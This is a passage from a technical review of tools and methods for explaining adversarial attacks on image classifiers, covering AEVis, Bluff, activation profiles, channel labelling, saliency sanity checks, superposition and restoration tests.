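AEVis found the pattern more often than DGR at every $K$. In a separate test on ten classes, AEVis also scored higher in every comparison except for a tie on snakes at $K=1$. But even with AEVis, about 96% of the triplets in the table did not have the pattern. The pattern was more common in some classes than in others. At $K=5$, the share was about 13% for pizzas and 3% for tuskers.

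A single dip in the last eight layers disqualifies a triplet, so the share can be low even if attacked images often diverge. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, eight rises in a row would occur 0.4% of the time (1 in 256). The observed pattern is about ten times as common as in this simple model. Wang and colleagues' finding may still hold as a tendency across many images, even though few follow it without interruption.

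The test is also circular. There is no correct datapath to compare with, so Cao and colleagues judge an extraction method to be better if it finds more of the pattern. A method that tended to create the pattern would also score well. Running the same test on attacked images that kept their original label would help, because an increase towards a class that the network didn't predict would have to come from something other than this tendency.

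### Two explanations of the same panda

The two AEVis papers analyse the same attacked panda image on ResNet-101 with the same expert's help, but they identify different root causes.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 11 panda pairs, all mistaken for guenons after the attack | One panda pair and the most similar of ten guenon pictures |
| Root cause of the missed panda | A channel for a black patch like a panda's ear doesn't respond | An earlier channel for black-and-white boundaries doesn't respond, so the ear channel doesn't either |
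| Reason for the monkey label | A dark strip between two bright ones in the top right corner activates a monkey-face channel | The attack creates something like an eye in that corner, and a monkey-face channel then responds |

In 2018, the expert compared the activations of the original and attacked panda images in each layer. Their cosine similarity stayed close to 1.0 until the layer with the ear channel, where it dropped sharply, and it kept falling towards zero in later layers. In 2020, he started from a similar ear channel, selected the positions that covered the ear, and used contribution analysis to trace the failure back to the boundary channel. He reached the same channel when he repeated the search from two later layers.

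The two accounts are compatible, because a missed boundary could cause a missed ear. The 2018 display could easily have hidden the earlier failure. If an attack silences one of a layer's 256 equally active channels, the cosine similarity is still 0.998. A small change in one channel can have little effect on such a measure and still have large effects in later layers.

The comparison also shows how much the "root cause" an expert finds depends on the available tools. The 2018 version had no contribution analysis, and the expert stopped at the layer where the activations visibly diverged. Once he could search backwards, he found an earlier cause. Similarly, the 2018 explanation for the cannon was that the network had missed the wheel, while the 2020 explanation was that an earlier channel had missed the wheel's shafts, perhaps because the attack blurred their edges. Every change inside the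 network ultimately comes from the altered pixels, so an analyst who searches further back can often find a still earlier cause.

The second analysis fills a gap in the first one's explanation of the monkey label. The dark strip between bright patches can't explain the error alone, because the unaltered panda has the same strip and the monkey-face channel didn't respond to it there. Cao and colleagues' expert traced the channel's response in the adversarial image back to a channel for animals' eyes, which had become active in the same corner. He concluded that the false eye and the strip together resembled a monkey's face.

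This corner also mattered in VGG-16, which labelled the transferred panda image as a beagle because a channel that detects a beagle's black nose responded to the panda's black ear. These explanations are plausible, but the expert based them on pictures of what each channel detects. He did not restore the boundary channel's activation to check whether the panda label came back.

### Bluff and the channels that only attacked images use

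AEVis follows a few images closely, whereas Massif and Bluff summarise hundreds at a time. Both tools study targeted attacks on InceptionV1. In Massif, Das and colleagues sort the most active channels into three groups:

- **Suppressed** channels respond strongly to the original images but not to the attacked ones.
- **Emphasised** channels respond strongly only after the attack.
- **Shared** channels respond strongly both times.

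In one example, an attack makes the network label pandas as armadillos. Three emphasised channels in a late layer respond to scales, baskets and bumpy textures. The user can trace the bumpy-texture channel back to four channels in the previous layer. One is a shared channel for black circles, and the other three are emphasised channels for spider legs, a granular texture and a white dog's hairy face.

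Massif's emphasised group mixes channels that real armadillos activate with channels that only the attack activates. Bluff separates the two by adding ordinary images of the target class. It then shows channels in four groups: those important only to the original class, only to the target class, to both, or only to attacked images.

Das and colleagues measure importance in two steps. They find the channel's highest activation anywhere in each image, then take the median over a set of images $S$:

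$$I_k(S) = \operatorname{median}_{x \in S}\; \max_{h,w}\, a_k(x)[h,w] .$$

An attack excites a channel by $I_k(\text{attacked}) - I_k(\text{original})$, and a negative value means the attack inhibits it. The median keeps a few extreme images from dominating, but it also hides features that appear in a minority of images. For example, a channel that responds strongly to 40% of the images and not at all to the rest has an importance of zero.

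Bluff measures a connection's influence by applying the weights between two channels to the first channel's activations, taking the largest result for each image, and then taking the median over the images. It draws stronger connections as thicker lines. Activations in this network are never negative, so a connection with only negative weights can't have a positive influence. Bluff can therefore show that an attack inhibited a channel, but its lines don't show which other channel inhibited it.

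In one of Das and colleagues' examples, PGD makes the network label diamondback snakes as vine snakes. Vine snakes are green, but the attack excites several channels that detect blue things, such as blue birds. Strong connections lead from these to channels for green leaves and green bumps, which are important to the vine-snake class. Das and colleagues suggest that the attack uses the blue channels as an indirect route to the green ones, and that a defence might block this route.

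### Do weaker attacks use more channels?

Bluff can also compare two attack strengths. It colours the inside of a channel's symbol if the weaker attack uses the channel and the outside if the stronger one does. For the snakes, Das and colleagues compared strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 and counted the channels that were important only to attacked images. They did the same for two other pairs of classes.

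| Original class and target class | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

In the snake example, the 28 channels responded to things as varied as spider legs and car hoods. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks succeed by exciting many unrelated features, an effect they call "death by a thousand cuts".

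However, the way Bluff selects channels could produce the same numbers. In each layer, it keeps the ten most important channels for each of the two classes and the top five for each attack strength. If these cut-offs apply to the counts, Bluff selects the same number of channels for both attacks, at most 45 across its nine layers. A higher count for the weaker attack would then mean that more of its selected channels are missing from both classes' top tens, not that it uses more channels overall.

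This can happen even if the attack doesn't change those channels. The invented layer below has 25 channels. The weak attack moves the activations halfway from the original class to the target class, and the strong attack moves them most of the way.

| Channels | Original images | Target images | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten for the original class | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Ten for the target class | 2 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
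| Five general ones | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The five general channels have an activation of 7 throughout and are not among the ten most active for either class. Under the weak attack they are the five most active channels, so Bluff would count all five as important only to attacked images. Under the strong attack the target-class channels become more active than they are, and the count drops to zero.

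The images may also differ between the two attacks, because for each strength Bluff uses only the images that the attack succeeded on. A weak attack succeeds mainly on images that are easily misclassified, which may be less typical of their class and contain more unrelated objects.

Other research makes it plausible that many small changes can add up to a successful attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks store more features than they have channels, so the features overlap. An attacker can then activate one feature by slightly activating many unrelated ones that overlap with it. In small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, clean inputs activated only a few features that interfered with each other, while attacked inputs activated many. This mechanism could explain the spider legs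 and car hoods, but it applies to adversarial examples in general and doesn't imply that weak attacks should rely on more unrelated features than strong ones.

A fairer comparison would use the same images at both budgets and count the channels whose activation differs from its value on the clean image by more than a fixed amount. In the invented layer, this count would always exclude the general channels. Das and colleagues have published Bluff's data and code, including the script that computes importance, so others could also check whether the result holds at different cut-offs.

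### Activation profiles

AEVis and Bluff both reduce each layer to selected channels. Cantareira and colleagues first use all of each layer's outputs to find the layer where the attacked image diverges, then examine individual channels. They argue that a distance between two images means little by itself, partly because layers differ in size and typical activation strength. Their tool therefore also displays a background of ordinary images to show whether the attacked image is moving towards another class.

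For each layer, the tool uses UMAP to reduce the outputs to a single number per image. UMAP is a projection method that, like t-SNE, tries to keep similar images close together. An added constraint keeps each group of images in roughly the same position from layer to layer. The line joining an image's positions across the layers is called its activation profile. The analyst looks for where the lines of the original and attacked images separate. A line's height is meaningful only relative to the background groups.

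Cantareira and colleagues first tried this on a small network for handwritten digits, with four convolutional layers of 4, 8, 16 and 32 channels. PGD reduced its accuracy from 99% to 1.6%. After the attack, the network misclassified one zero as a nine. The two lines for this zero stayed fairly close through the second layer and separated at the third. By the fourth, the attacked zero was among the nines.

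In the third layer, the attack weakened channels that respond to curves at the lower left, which are typical of a zero. It strengthened responses to vertical branching shapes on the right, which favour a nine. Cantareira and colleagues then compared each channel's change with the usual difference between zeros and nines, and the two matched in four of the 16 channels. Several others, such as channels 5, 6 and 7, changed a lot in ways that seemed unrelated to either digit.

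The second network was MobileNetV2, which has 157 layers. It recognised a panda with 93% confidence but labelled the attacked version as a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, with 99% confidence. A plot of all the layers would have been unreadable, so Cantareira and colleagues first chose 11 spread across the network. The lines separated between the ends of blocks 14 and 15. The researchers then displayed every layer in block 15 and found a clear separation at the layer "block_15_project".

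Within that layer, they took the 20 channels that had changed most and highlighted four that also had large outputs. Channels 34 and 143 were stronger for the original panda, and channels 89 and 152 were stronger for the attacked one.

Cantareira and colleagues saw a sudden separation in all their experiments. This seems to answer an AEVis expert's question about whether the difference arises at a critical layer or builds up gradually. However, UMAP may exaggerate the jump. It places an image according to its nearest neighbours, so an attacked panda image that moves steadily towards the dogs may stay with the pandas until most of its neighbours are dogs, then switch groups within one layer. The attacks were also strong. If the budget of 0.3 is an $L_\infty$ limit on a scale from 0 to 1, it allows changes of about 76 brightness steps, more than nine times the usual 8/255. A smaller budget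 might produce a more gradual separation.

An analyst can check for a jump without a projection by measuring how close the image is to the average of each class in every layer. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes a test of this kind on a ResNet-20 whose classes form compact groups. The cosine similarity between a clean image and the centre of its correct class rose gradually from layer to layer, while the similarity for attacked images deviated from this pattern. A threshold on the similarity detected 80.28% of the adversarial examples.

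The choice of background images also affects the profiles. For the panda, Cantareira and colleagues used 2,000 pictures from five animal classes, because a sample from all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have filled the display with irrelevant groups. They admit that an unrepresentative background makes the profiles less useful. They also warn that the channels with the largest changes may not be responsible for the label, and suggest combining their tool with AEVis.

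The same warning applies to whole layers. In a model that controls a robot from camera images, *PASA-KV* (2026) measured how far an attack moved the internal image data in each of 30 layers and how badly attacking that layer disrupted the robot's behaviour. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.32 for one kind of internal data and 0.53 for the other. The disruption also depended on how much the part of the model that chooses actions relied on the altered data, so a small change could matter more than a large one.

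## Working out what a vulnerable neuron responds to

An AEVis user's conclusion that a network missed a panda's ear depends on someone having worked out that a particular channel detects ears. The tools offer three kinds of pictures for this: real images that strongly activate the channel, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and maps of where covering part of an image changes the channel's response. Receptive-field masks are a quicker but coarser substitute for these maps.

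### Real images, synthetic images and covered patches

The simplest way to see what a channel responds to is to look at real images that activate it strongly, usually called dataset examples. The tool runs the network on a large set of ordinary images, records the channel's highest activation in each, and shows the top few images, often cropped around the spot where the activation peaked. Each run covers every channel, so 50,000 images take 50,000 runs no matter how many channels the analyst looks at later.

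Photographs are easy to recognise, but they contain many things. If the top images all show pandas, the channel may respond to the ears, the fur or the bamboo. Cropping helps mainly in early layers. According to Liu and colleagues, every pixel influences each activation from about the tenth layer of ResNet-101, so no crop can isolate the cause. An analyst might conclude that a channel detects whole pandas when it detects only their heads.

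Feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, builds an image from scratch. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation $a_k$ of channel $k$. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is close to what PGD does, with the channel's activation in place of the loss and no perturbation budget. The results can look like adversarial noise too. As *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) explains, extreme pixels and high-frequency patterns can activate a channel strongly without resembling any real image. Most tools therefore maximise $a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ is a penalty such as total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.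 A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother picture.

At 500 steps per channel, a layer of 512 channels needs 256,000 forward and backward passes. The synthetic image also depends on the random start, and Li and colleagues avoided the method because this randomness makes channels hard to compare. But the method can separate things that always occur together in photographs, such as a panda's ears and its fur. Bluff shows a synthetic image and several dataset examples side by side for each channel.

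Discrepancy maps are better for finding the part of a particular image that a channel responds to. AEVis takes them from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. The version in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and store the channel's grid of activations, $A_k(x)$.
2. Cover a small square $P$ of the image and run the network again. AEVis uses squares of 8 × 8 pixels.
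3. Add up the absolute changes, $\sum |A_k(x) - A_k(x^{(P)})|$, where $x^{(P)}$ is the image with the square covered, and add the total to the map at every pixel of the square.
4. Move the square and repeat.

A 224 × 224 image needs 784 runs if the squares don't overlap and 47,089 if the square moves one pixel at a time. Li and colleagues considered these maps close to exact but thought they took too much computation for their tool. Using the absolute value in step 3 can also mislead, because a channel that detects edges may respond to the edges of the covering square, and the map will then mark a harmless area as important. Keeping the sign of the change avoids this, since covering something the channel detects should lower its activation.

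An analyst can start with dataset examples, then make discrepancy maps for a dozen of them, and use feature visualisation when the photographs have too much in common. Several maps are better than one because the analyst can look for what they share, which is how Liu and colleagues identified the white-stripe channel in the sheepdog case.

### Channels with several meanings

All three methods encourage the analyst to give a channel one label, but many channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Das and colleagues mention polysemantic channels as one reason the channels used for original and attacked images overlap so much.

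The most common explanation for a channel having several meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has channels by spreading each feature over several channels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists other possible causes, including noise and some kinds of regularisation during training. A channel can therefore have several meanings even in a layer with enough channels to give each feature its own.

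If a channel responds to several things and one of them produces higher activations than the others, the channel's top images may show only that one. Suppose a channel reaches 8 to 10 on dog faces and 4 to 6 on car wheels. The top nine images out of 50,000 will all be dog faces. If an attack on an image of a plane then raises the channel from 0 to 5, the analyst may report that the network detected a dog's face in the plane, although real images with an activation of 5 mostly show wheels. It makes more sense to look at ordinary images whose activation is close to the value the channel reached under attack.

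Feature visualisation can also miss some of what a neuron responds to, because each run of gradient ascent finds only one peak in the neuron's activation. Starting from different noise, or penalising images that resemble each other, may reveal other peaks. If a channel's visualisation shows dog faces on one run and wheels on the next, the channel probably responds to both.

### Synthetic images that misrepresent a channel

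Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can have nothing to do with a channel's normal work. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, the network that Bluff and Massif examine. In their example, one unit $F$ responds to feathers and another, $D$, to doughnuts. A third unit $E$ outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. The rest of the circuit amounts to

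$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C,$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $k$ is larger than any activation. For a natural image, $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the new unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the optimised picture shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues changed the pictures for the whole last layer in this way, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

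A second way to manipulate feature visualisations does not require a detector for synthetic images. Feature visualisation usually drives a unit far above its highest activation on natural images. The researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that were inactive below this level and determined the visualisation above it. All 512 channels in one layer then produced nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change.

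The test on an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more, because few analysts will face a sabotaged network. Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic images for the output units, whose correct meanings are known, and fed them back into the network. A synthetic image that represents cats well should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured the similarity between activations with rank correlations, scaled so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

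This result covers pictures of output units, whereas Bluff's users look at channels in the middle of the network. It is still a good reason not to assume that a synthetic image and a photograph produce a high activation in the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what feature visualisation can guarantee. Suppose an analyst knows the images that give a channel its lowest and highest activations, 0 and 10. Guessing 5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 5, and no method that uses only those two images and their values can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because many different functions share the same extremes. This is a worst case, and a real channel may be much easier to predict. They recommend using feature visualisation to form ideas rather than confirm them, and always combining it with real images, although they note that someone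 can manipulate a network's dataset examples as well.

More recently, researchers have tried to make the pictures more useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 174 participants saw synthetic images for a unit and then two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered. They then chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Their success depended on both the visualisation method and the network. *VITAL* (2025) brings synthetic images closer to the distribution of real ones. In a study with 58 volunteers, its pictures were easier to interpret than those of other methods, especially for some animals and for objects such as hamburgers and grand pianos. The first experiment is more relevant to attack analysis because it tests whether people can predict the network's behaviour, and a picture that is easy to name may still be a poor guide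 to what the unit does.

### Maps that barely depend on the weights

Saliency maps mark the pixels that matter most to a model's output. Many need only one backward pass, so they could be a faster alternative to a discrepancy map, which takes hundreds of runs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps at each step. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

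When all the network's weights were randomized, maps made from the plain gradient changed a great deal, as did those from GradCAM, which scales the last convolutional layer's channels by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map as before. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without having learned anything about them.

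Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a blank image, a bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But a person looking at the outline would have missed that the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the calculation included whether each pixel counted for or against the class.

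*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, even an untrained network's map may outline it. Its experiments used pictures with two objects and separate networks trained to name one or the other, so the correct region was known. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the object that determined the label. The original failure shows that a plausible outline is weak evidence, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless.

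*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to an image model called HiT, found that the maps changed considerably, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result doesn't establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The test is also useful for checking a channel's label. If the channel's discrepancy maps look the same after the analyst randomises the layers up to the channel, the maps reflect the images rather than anything the channel has learned.

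### Patterns that people can't see

A label can be accurate for ordinary photographs and still misdescribe an attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that help a network to classify them but are too faint for people to notice. For two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

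$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such features, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the input.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong:

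1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by moving every class on by one, so that planes became cars.
3. They used 100 steps of PGD, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, to push the image towards the target class.
4. They gave the altered image the target's label. A picture of a plane that still looked like a plane was now labelled "car".
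5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
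| Attacked images, every label moved on by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because learning from the visible content would have taught the network the wrong answers. It would have called a normal plane a car and scored close to zero. The new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

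Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, and removed part of the vulnerability by changing only the training data. They made images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. When attacks could change each test image by an $L_2$ distance of up to 0.25, the new network classified 48.2% of them correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images.

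Real cars have both wheels and any faint patterns that go with cars, so a channel that responds to either will have wheels in all its top images. If an attack activates the channel through the faint pattern, an analyst who has labelled it a wheel detector will wrongly conclude that the network detected wheels, even though the label fits every photograph they checked. Feature visualisation is unlikely to expose the mistake. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the constraints researchers add to make explanations look natural can hide features that the network uses, and a smoothness penalty suppresses fine patterns like these.

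Their conclusion has limits. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features and from which a new network learns nothing useful, so these features aren't the only cause of vulnerability. They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that recognisable features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. This doesn't affect the shifted-label version, where relying on recognisable features lowers accuracy.

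Some attacks change features that people recognise. Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that follow visible structure, so an attack that pushes such a network towards "cat" is more likely to produce something catlike. The evidence is weaker for ordinary networks. In Li and colleagues' plane example, the newly active channel responded at the plane's wheels rather than in the empty sky, which suggests the attack changed how the network processed a visible object. But a faint pattern placed over the wheels could produce the same mask.

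An analyst can measure whether an attack lowers the activation of a channel that responds to ears in photographs. That measurement describes the network, so the analyst needs separate evidence to claim that the attack hid the ear in the image.

### Superposition and interference

Superposition offers another explanation of how a wheel channel can become active without a wheel. If a layer stores each feature $i$ as a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1, with strength $a_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

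$$\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activations. The sum is interference from other features that overlap with $j$. In ordinary images it stays small because few features are active at once. But suppose 20 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "wheel". If an attacker raises each of them by 0.5, the reading for "wheel" rises by 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1, although nothing in the image resembles a wheel.

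Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to represent many classes in a narrow layer. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between classes and compared it with the one PGD found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

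They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final one. In one attack that made a network label a truck as a car, the perturbation also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps. Across CIFAR-10 attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a layer of two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The network with the 0.89 correlation was only 58.7% accurate, but strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is always the cause.

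Gorton and Lewis looked for the same effect in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into a larger set of features that are rarely active. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. A label based on the one or two most changed channels would miss most of these changes. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations more easily in adversarially trained versions of the network, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could vary superposition directly only in small artificial networks, where increasing it made attacks more damaging.

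If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should generally reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it can do the opposite. They also used sparse autoencoders, and estimated the number of features from each one's share $p_i$ of the total activation:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

$F$ is the effective number of features in a layer. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$, while a layer dominated by one feature gives a value close to 1. Dividing $F$ by the number of channels measures superposition. In small networks, adversarial training increased the number of features on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the number by up to half in the early layers and raised it as much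 as fourfold in the late ones.

The two results may be compatible. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features to become robust, while those without it have to drop some. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take up far more of a ResNet18's capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. But the two teams measured superposition differently, and neither varied it directly in a full-sized image classifier, so how much it contributes to vulnerability remains unknown.

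Superposition and non-robust features can both contribute to a network's vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks learned something useful from Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled images because the perturbations combined many genuine features that interfere with one another. Under either explanation, a channel's response to an attacked image may have little to do with the object named in the image's label.

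### Checking a label before relying on it

A channel's label can be easy to explain after the fact, as the panda-to-armadillo attack shows. The attack excited a channel labelled "brown bird", and Das and colleagues explain that armadillos also have small, roundish, brown bodies. That may be right, but the same explanation would have worked equally well for a channel labelled "stones".

Random images give a better idea of how specific a label is. The analyst can draw 100 ordinary images at random from those that clearly activate the channel and count how many contain the labelled object, then take another 100 images that contain the object and count how many activate the channel. If 90 of the wheel pictures activate a "wheel" channel but only 30 of the active images contain wheels, the channel responds to wheels and to many other things. A few of the random images should activate the channel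 about as strongly as the attacked image does.

A second analyst should check the labels without knowing the attack, the classes or which label the first analyst gave each channel. Free descriptions are hard to compare, so the second analyst gets the pictures for 20 channels and the 20 labels in random order, and pairs them up. Guessing would produce one correct pair on average. If the second analyst gets only three or four right, most of the labels are too vague or too personal to support an explanation of the attack.

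The analyst should also write down a prediction before looking at the channel's response to new images. The covered-photograph task in *Sparks of Explainability* is easy to adapt. For a supposed ear channel, the analyst takes 20 new panda photographs and makes two copies of each, one with the ears covered and one with an equally large patch of fur covered. The prediction is that the copy with visible ears will activate the channel more. Guessing would get 15 or more of the 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. The analyst can then repeat the test on attacked panda images that still activate the channel. If covering the ears no longer reduces activation more than covering fur does, the ear label doesn't hold for the attacked images.

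## Testing whether a suspected weak point is real

Even a correctly labelled channel may have little to do with the error. An analyst who suspects a channel could mean either that these attacked images fool the network largely by changing that channel, or that the network would be more robust without it. Papers on visual tools often don't separate these two claims. Cao and colleagues look for the "root cause" of an error and propose basing targeted defences on what they find, and Das and colleagues suggest that defences could block the pathways an attack exploits.

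An analyst can test whether a channel carries the attack's effect by keeping the attacked images fixed and changing the channel's activation. Testing whether the network would be more robust without the channel requires changing the network itself and then generating new adversarial examples against the changed network.

### Restoring and inserting activations

The most direct test of a channel's role is to restore its clean activation while the network processes the attacked image:

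1. Run the network on the clean image $x$ and store the activations of the layer that contains the suspected channels.
2. Run it on the attacked image $x'$, but overwrite the suspected channels with their stored values.
3. Let the remaining layers compute a label from this mixture.
4. Repeat this for every fooled image and count how many get their true label back. Count images that switch to a different wrong label separately.

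Insertion is the reverse. The analyst puts the attacked activations into the clean run and counts how many correct predictions break. If $g$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, $S$ is the set of suspected channels and $\bar S$ is all the others, the two tests compute

$$\text{restoration: } g\big(h_S(x),\, h_{\bar S}(x')\big), \qquad \text{insertion: } g\big(h_S(x'),\, h_{\bar S}(x)\big),$$

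where $h$ stands for the layer's activations. Coppola and Lee's experiment with first-layer channels was an insertion test.

Overwriting every channel in the layer should rescue every image. If it doesn't, the code has probably missed a route around the layer, such as a ResNet skip connection, which carries activations past a block.

Restoration and insertion can give conflicting results, as they do in the invented network with channels P, Q and R. In that network, "car" trailed "plane" by 2.9 before the attack and led by 4.4 after it. The table lists the lead of "car" and the resulting label after each intervention.

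| Channels changed | Restored in the attacked run | Inserted in the clean run | Set to zero in the attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.4, car | 0.1, car | 5.4, car |
| Q | 0.4, car | 1.1, car | −0.6, plane |
| R | 4.1, car | −2.6, plane | 4.0, car |
| P and Q | −2.6, plane | 4.1, car | 0.4, car |

Inserting either channel P or channel Q is enough to cause the error, but restoring only one of them doesn't undo it, because the attack moved the logits further than it needed to. An analyst who restored one channel at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing groups of channels as well as single ones helps avoid this mistake.

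The last column shows a removal test, which sets a channel to zero. This test needs no clean image, but it can mislead. Removing Q corrects the prediction even though restoring Q does not, because removal lowers Q to zero, below its clean activation of 0.5. Removing both P and Q fails, although restoring both works, because P was still supporting "plane".

For the last convolutional layer, the exact terms $C_k$ give the results of restoration and insertion without running the network again. The tests are most useful in earlier layers, where no simple sum predicts the outcome. However, mixing clean and attacked activations may create a combination that no real image produces, and later layers may respond to it oddly.

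### Controls and repeats

Restoring any ten channels undoes part of the attack, so the number of rescued images means little without a comparison. The analyst should repeat the test with about 100 random sets of ten channels from the same layer. If the chosen ten were no better than random, they would beat all 100 sets only about 1% of the time. The random sets should leave out channels that are inactive on both the clean and the attacked images, because these can't affect the result and would make the control too easy to beat.

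The ten most active channels are a harder comparison. They pass the largest values to the next layer, so restoring them might correct the predictions for many images regardless of how the attack works. If restoring them works as well as restoring the chosen ten, the analyst could have sorted the channels by activation instead of using the ranking.

Channels also tend to look best on the images the analyst used to choose them, so it is better to choose them on half the images and test them on the other half.

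A second attack can change the rescue rate for reasons unrelated to the channels. In the last layer, and with only two classes in contention, restoring the set $S$ brings back the true label when

$$\sum_{k \in S} C_k > m(x'),$$

where $m(x')$ is the wrong class's lead after the attack. A minimum-distance attack stops when this lead is barely above zero, so restoring almost any channel that helped the attack rescues the image. Insertion is correspondingly hard, because the inserted channels must supply nearly the whole change. PGD builds up a large lead, which makes restoration harder and insertion easier. The analyst should therefore compare the chosen channels with random ones under each attack, and not compare raw rescue rates between attacks.

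Repeating the test on a network trained from another random seed takes more work, because channel 403 in one network has no particular relation to channel 403 in another. The analyst has to rank the new network's channels, choose ten and run the test on those. If the chosen channels beat the controls in only one of five networks, the finding probably depends on that network's weights and is weak evidence about the architecture.

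### Attacking the altered network

To test whether the network would be more robust without the suspected channels, the analyst disables them, or retrains the network without them, and then attacks the altered network. The new attack must use the altered network's weights and gradients. Reusing the old adversarial images is not enough, because they were designed to fool the original network.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD makes it misclassify 850 of those 900. An analyst has used other images to choose ten suspicious channels in a middle layer. The figures for random channels are averages over 100 sets.

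| Test | Chosen ten | Ten most active | Ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled images rescued by restoration, out of 850 | 595 (70%) | 153 (18%) | 34 (4%) |
| Clean images broken by insertion, out of 900 | 495 (55%) | 108 (12%) | 18 (2%) |

The analyst then sets the chosen ten channels permanently to zero and, as a control, does the same with random sets of ten.

| Correct predictions, out of 1,000 images | Original network | Chosen ten disabled | Ten random disabled |
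|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 900 | 880 | 895 |
| Old attacked images | 50 | 560 | 80 |
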